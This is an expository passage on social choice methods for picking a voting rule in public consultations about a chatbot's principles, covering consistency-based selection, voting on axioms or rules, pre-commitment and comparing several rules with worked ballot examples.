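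If A and B in the 51–49 example are competing values and neither is the correct answer, no fact about the voters will settle which option should win. People can know exactly how all 100 voters rank the options and still disagree about whether a narrow majority should prevail over a compromise that nobody ranks last. They disagree about what a group owes its members. They can reason about that question, but a developer may have to choose a rule before they agree.

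## Methods for choosing a rule when axioms leave several

In the chatbot example, two conditions narrowed five rules to the Borda count and Copeland. The developer still has to pick one, and D wins under Borda while E wins under Copeland. Researchers have proposed several procedures for picking a rule, most of which replace that choice with another that may be easier to defend.

### Picking the most consistent rule

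Berker and colleagues would pick the rule whose result depends least on who happened to take part. If organisers repeated a consultation with other people from the same public, a consistent rule would give nearly the same ranking again. Organisers usually have only one set of ballots, so the method, called Aggregation by Consistency (AbC), makes two sets out of it:

1. List the acceptable rules.
2. Toss a coin for each voter to divide the ballots into two groups.
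3. Apply each rule to both groups and measure how far its two rankings disagree.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, and pick the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

A pair of options adds 1 to the disagreement if the two rankings put them in opposite orders, and ½ if either ranking ties them. Without the penalty for ties, a rule that declared every option equal would be perfectly consistent. A rule that always ranked the options alphabetically would be perfectly consistent even with the penalty, so the list should include only rules that treat all options alike.

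Berker and colleagues illustrate the method with three equal groups, which rank the options A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, C, A. They use two rules, plurality and veto (the option with the fewest last places wins). The table assumes two people per group and adds the Borda count as a third rule. The highest possible disagreement is 3.

| Rule | One ballot of each kind on both sides | Both A, B, C ballots on one side, both A, C, B on the other, one B, C, A on each | Average over all 64 divisions |
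|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Borda | 0 | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Veto | 1.5 | 3 | 2.44 |

AbC picks plurality because first places vary less between the groups than lower places. The choice doesn't change the result here, since plurality and Borda both rank the options in the order A, B, C on the full set of ballots.

The choice of rule would matter on the 55 ballots, but AbC has little basis for choosing there. D leads E by only two Borda points, and E leads D by only one vote head-to-head. In roughly three quarters of random divisions, the two groups would rank D and E in opposite orders with either Borda points or a head-to-head vote. AbC might still favour one rule because it orders the other three policies more consistently between groups, but that is a poor reason to prefer D or E.

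Berker and colleagues prove that AbC responds sensibly to some changes in the ballots. If every voter reverses their ranking, AbC switches to the mirror image of the points system it picked before, such as veto in place of plurality. If everything below first place is pure noise, it picks plurality. But AbC has a serious fault, which is that moving an option up on some ballots can lower it in the final ranking by changing which rule AbC picks. This can happen even if extra support never hurts an option under any rule on the list. The developer in the chatbot example rejected instant runoff for the same fault. No method can avoid it if it treats voters alike and switches to the mirror-image rule when all ballots are reversed, although Berker and colleagues rarely saw the fault occur in experiments.

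The answer is easy to compute for a short list of rules. If the list includes every possible points system, even deciding whether one of them gives identical rankings for a single division is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Berker and colleagues searched for good points systems by trial and error, mostly using ten random divisions, and each experiment took at most three hours on a laptop.

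In tests of the method on artificial ballots from two standard models of noisy judgement, the rule designed for each model was both the most consistent and the closest to the correct ranking. For 119 applications for telescope time, ranking by average score gave a disagreement of 0.364, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). The median gave 0.371, the highest score alone gave 0.409, and the lowest alone gave 0.444. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking on both sides of every division, but it was not always the same rule. Instant runoff, which the cities used, was sometimes the least consistent.

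Consistency is different from fairness, however. When a large public splits 60–40 between two lists of principles, choosing the most approved principles and using a proportional rule are both highly consistent. AbC gives no good basis for choosing between them, although the choice matters a great deal for the smaller bloc.

AbC therefore replaces the direct choice of a rule with choices about which rules to compare, how to measure disagreement and whether to value consistency. It suits collecting annotators' judgements for training, where a developer has thousands of prompts and worries that the model will reflect whichever annotators happened to be available. With about 15 people per prompt, as in CoVal, splitting them in two would leave only seven or eight in each group, but the developer could average the disagreement over all the prompts and pick one rule for the whole dataset. The method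 treats ballots as fixed, so it is less safe where participants have a stake in the result and know that their votes will help to choose the rule.

### Letting people choose axioms

Few members of the public have a view on Copeland's rule, but many could say whether an option that beats every rival should win. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) examine ways to turn such views into a decision. They use "axiom" broadly to mean a standard for the rule (treat all voters alike), the outcome (the chatbot must never reveal private data), or the fit between outcome and ballots (an option cannot win if everyone prefers a particular rival).

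In one procedure, which Schmidtlein and Endriss call Voting by Axioms, the group ranks the axioms by priority. The organisers go down the list until they reach an axiom that leaves only one possible winner given the ballots. Suppose the first axiom requires that an option with more than half the first places wins, the second that a Condorcet winner wins, and the third that the Borda winner wins. On the 55 ballots, no policy has more than 18 first places, so the first axiom does not apply, and E wins under the second. If the group had put the Borda axiom above the Condorcet axiom, D would have won, so the order of the axioms decides between D and E.

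Organisers could instead ask people which axioms they hold and use the rule that satisfies the most people. If everyone's axioms concern only the rule, the organisers can find that rule before anyone votes. Abramowitz and Mattei show that if some people judge the rule and others judge how well the outcome fits the ballots, there may be no single rule that satisfies the most people for every possible set of ballots.

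Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes skipping the choice of rule. Each person names the procedure they think is right, which counts as a vote for the option that procedure selects, and the group adopts the option with the most votes. Suppose 40% of the group favours Borda, 35% Copeland and 25% Coombs' method. On the 55 ballots, Copeland and Coombs both elect E and Borda does not, so E wins by 60% to 40% even though Borda has the most supporters. This lets people who disagree about procedure count towards the same result, but it counts them by plurality, and a supporter of another rule could object to that.

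People can also argue about axioms one case at a time. *Arguing about voting rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) used tools from automated reasoning to produce formal justifications for a voting rule, according to Berker and colleagues. A simple argument of this general sort might start with three people who rank the options X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. The first two ballots are exact opposites, so they cancel out. The remaining ballot puts Y first, so Y should win, although plurality gives a three-way tie. Anyone who disagrees has to say which step is wrong, which is easier to discuss than the merits of plurality in general.

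If a panel can't agree on the axioms through argument, it has to vote on them, and the majority can then endorse a set of axioms that no rule satisfies. For instance, 60% of the panel might insist on electing any Condorcet winner, and a different 60% might insist on the condition about combining two groups, but Young proved that the two requirements are incompatible. Leaving the choice to experts would not help either, since social choice theorists have not agreed on the best rule.

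The main drawback is the time required. Participants need examples and discussion to understand what accepting an axiom implies, so the approach suits a citizens' assembly that meets for several days better than a thousand people who each spend 15 minutes online. Organisers should hold the discussion before anyone knows which chatbot policies are competing because, as Berker and colleagues note, people in many real cases prefer the voting rules that help their favourite candidate.

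### Voting on the voting rule

If people prefer rules that help their favourite option, a vote on the rule may only repeat the vote on the options. On the 55 ballots, five rules elect five different policies. Plurality elects A and Borda elects D, so voters who care only about the result will rank plurality where they ranked A, Borda where they ranked D, and so on. The ballots are then the same except for the names of the options, so each of the five rules elects itself. Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example of this with 19 voters and four rules.

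This vote does produce a winner when only Borda and Copeland are on the ballot. The 28 people who prefer E to D vote for Copeland, which wins by 28 to 27. Counting the votes by either rule gives this result, because both amount to majority rule when there are two options. But supporters of Borda could fairly complain that the vote just repeats the head-to-head contest between D and E, which they already thought was the wrong way to decide. Whoever chose to put two rules on the ballot instead of five also largely determined the result.

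Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which rules would always choose themselves. He considered rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous first choices, and required each to choose itself over any set of rivals on any ballots. With three or more options, only dictatorships meet this requirement. Koray and Slinko show how the Borda count fails it. Two people rank five options A, B, C, D, E, and a third ranks them E, B, C, D, A. The Borda count elects B by nine points to A's eight. If the group then uses the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and a dictatorship of the first person, who would pick A, the dictatorship wins because two of the three prefer A to B.

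No real consultation would consider a dictatorship as a candidate rule, and Koray and Slinko agree that this makes the test too strict. They tried admitting only rules that never pick an option if everyone prefers another, but this barely helps. A rule on this restricted list that always chooses itself is either a dictatorship or a rule that excludes those unanimously rejected options and then picks whichever remaining one a particular person likes least.

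In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) propose a weaker test that suits organisations which amend their rules over time. In their model, a group votes on proposals to change the status quo, and its rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Members don't yet know what the proposals will be, only how likely each member is to support one. A rule is self-stable if no other threshold would get enough votes under that rule to replace it.

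If all members are equally likely to want change, majority rule is self-stable, and with an odd number of members it is the only such rule. More varied groups may have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe a group of five in which three people each have a 50% chance of supporting a proposal, a fourth has a 37.5% chance, and a fifth has an 18.75% chance. The first three would like a threshold of two votes, the fourth would like three, and the fifth would like four. If the threshold is three, the first three people can lower it to two, but the other two can then raise it again. Everyone would raise a threshold of one or lower a threshold of five, and four people would lower a threshold of four, so no threshold is self-stable.

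Many organisations therefore make their rules harder to change than their policies. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is always self-stable in this model. Requiring only two-thirds to change it may not be enough. If 11 members of a group of 16 support nearly every proposal, they can lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority. Rules are even less stable when they are easier to change than policies. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. They lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, too little to approve a school bond under either threshold.

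Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that count all voters equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction, partly with blockchain organisations in mind. The paper considers rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes prevail. Dictatorship is the only stable one if members are equally likely to support or oppose each proposal, independently of one another, and those with no preference between two rules may vote either way. But nearly every reasonable rule is stable for some set of beliefs about future proposals. Stability is also weak evidence that a rule is good, since a dictator can keep a dictatorship in place indefinitely.

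Any vote on the rule needs a rule of its own. Buchanan and Tullock raised this problem for constitutional decisions in 1962, asking, "How is the rule itself chosen?" The regress is harmless if every plausible rule for the higher vote gives the same answer, as in the contest between Borda and Copeland. Otherwise, it has to be stopped by decree or by agreement. Voting on the rule is therefore of little use in a single consultation, but a permanent public panel that regularly revises a chatbot's principles will need some way to amend its procedures. The drawbacks are that this adds a layer of voting and that a high threshold for amendments can keep a bad rule in place.

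### Committing to a rule before the votes

Organisers can instead choose a rule themselves and publish it before voting opens. Because they don't yet know the votes, they can't pick the rule for its result.

The commitment has to cover the rule's details as well as its name. "We will use group-aware consensus", for example, does not specify the number of opinion groups, the treatment of missing votes or the length of the list, each of which can change which statements are selected. The organisers should also publish their criteria for removing and merging statements, their method for breaking ties, and preferably the code. They can find mistakes by running the code on invented ballots or on votes from an older consultation.

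Publishing the rule early also lets outsiders check what the organisers say they did. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that outsiders can often see the ballots and the result but not the rule, because a rule also determines what would have happened with other ballots. If E wins, an organiser could claim to have used Copeland, Coombs or any other method that elects E on those ballots. If the code is published, anyone can run the alternative methods.

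Timing also matters for participants, who can bargain over a rule more freely while they are still unsure which rule would help them. In Barberà and Jackson's model, once people know which side they are on, a vote to change a threshold of a majority or more cannot affect the decision. If a proposal has enough support to pass, its opponents are too few to change the rule, and if it doesn't, its supporters are too few.

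Committing to a rule early gives less protection if the organisers can predict the votes. A developer could use a language model to simulate the public's votes, count them under five rules and announce the rule that produces the policy it wants. As a safeguard, an outside body could choose the rule, or the organisers could announce several acceptable rules and draw one by public lottery after voting closes. With a lottery, though, the losers may find it hard to accept that the draw decided the outcome.

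Committing to a rule in advance can also leave organisers with an unsuitable one. They might plan to choose the most approved statements, then discover that the public has split into two hostile blocs, one of which would have none of its statements chosen. They can prepare for this, for example by promising to use a proportional rule if the blocs meet a stated test of polarisation. Participants who know the rule can also vote tactically. These drawbacks are usually worth accepting when a company has money or reputation at stake in the answer and will adopt the result directly, as with a public constitution.

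### Running several rules and publishing the differences

Organisers who have no decisive reason to prefer one rule can run several. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, for example, applies several rules to election ballots. A consultation could then adopt any option that all its chosen rules select.

Suppose 100 people, 60 in group A and 40 in group B, vote on ten statements for a chatbot's constitution, which has room for six. The organisers try three rules: choosing the most approved statements, bridging (ranking statements by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates) and proportional approval voting.

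| Statement | Group A | Group B | Total | Most approved | Bridging | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100 | in | in | in |
| 4 and 5 | 100% | 0% | 60 | in | out | in |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 40 | out | out | in |
| 7 | 40% | 50% | 44 | in | in | out |
| 8 | 35% | 45% | 39 | out | in | out |
| 9 | 30% | 40% | 34 | out | in | out |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 22 | out | out | out |

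The proportional rule ranks statement 6 above statement 7, even though statement 7 has more supporters. After statements 1 to 5 are selected, members of group A agree with five of them and members of group B with three. Statement 6 then adds 40/4 = 10 points, while statement 7 adds 24/6 + 20/4 = 9.

All three rules select statements 1, 2 and 3, so the organisers can adopt these without deciding which rule is best. All three reject statement 10. The organisers still have to fill the three remaining places from the other six statements.

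Filling those places by majority vote among the rules would admit statements 4, 5 and 7, since two of the three rules select each of them. This gives the same list that the most-approved rule produces by itself, with none of group B's own statements. The outcome also depends on which rules the organisers included. If they replaced the bridging rule with a second proportional rule that agreed with the first, two rules would select statement 6 and only one would select statement 7.

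There are better ways to deal with the remainder:

- **Leave the places empty.** A constitution with three principles may be good enough, and the developer can avoid claiming public support for the rest.
- **Use the purpose of the list.** A constitution for one chatbot favours statements 7, 8 and 9, while a summary of public opinion should include statement 6.
- **Look for a new statement.** Participants could try to draft a version of 4 or 6 that the other group accepts, then vote again.
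- **Let users decide.** If statement 4 asks for blunt answers and statement 6 for gentle ones, the developer can offer a setting. This would not work for a principle about helping people to make weapons, because the user is not the only person affected.
- **Make an open decision.** A named person or board can choose among the contested statements and publish its reasons, along with the table.

In the last case, the organisers still decide, but within limits that everyone can see. In this example, they could not drop statement 1 or include statement 10 and still say that the votes supported their decision.

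The organisers also need to report accurately that all three rules select statements 1, 2 and 3 on these ballots. Abramowitz and Mattei warn against giving different people different explanations of one decision. It would be misleading to tell supporters of bridging that the organisers used the bridging rule, and supporters of proportionality that they used a proportional one.

Adding rules can only shorten the shared list, because a statement stays on it only if every rule selects it. One badly chosen rule could empty the list. Organisers should therefore name the rules in advance and include only those they would be willing to use alone. The statements that remain may also be vague, like several in Anthropic's public constitution.

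Running more rules takes almost no work once the ballots are in, but explaining the differences takes effort, and a company may dislike publishing evidence that its result could have gone another way. The method works best for lists of principles and sets of acceptable answers, where organisers can adopt part of the result and leave the rest open. It helps less when a chatbot must have a single default. If every rule chooses the same answer, as in the beef consultation, the developer can use it with some confidence. If some rules choose D and others choose E, the developer needs a tie-breaking procedure, which it should have announced before the votes came in.
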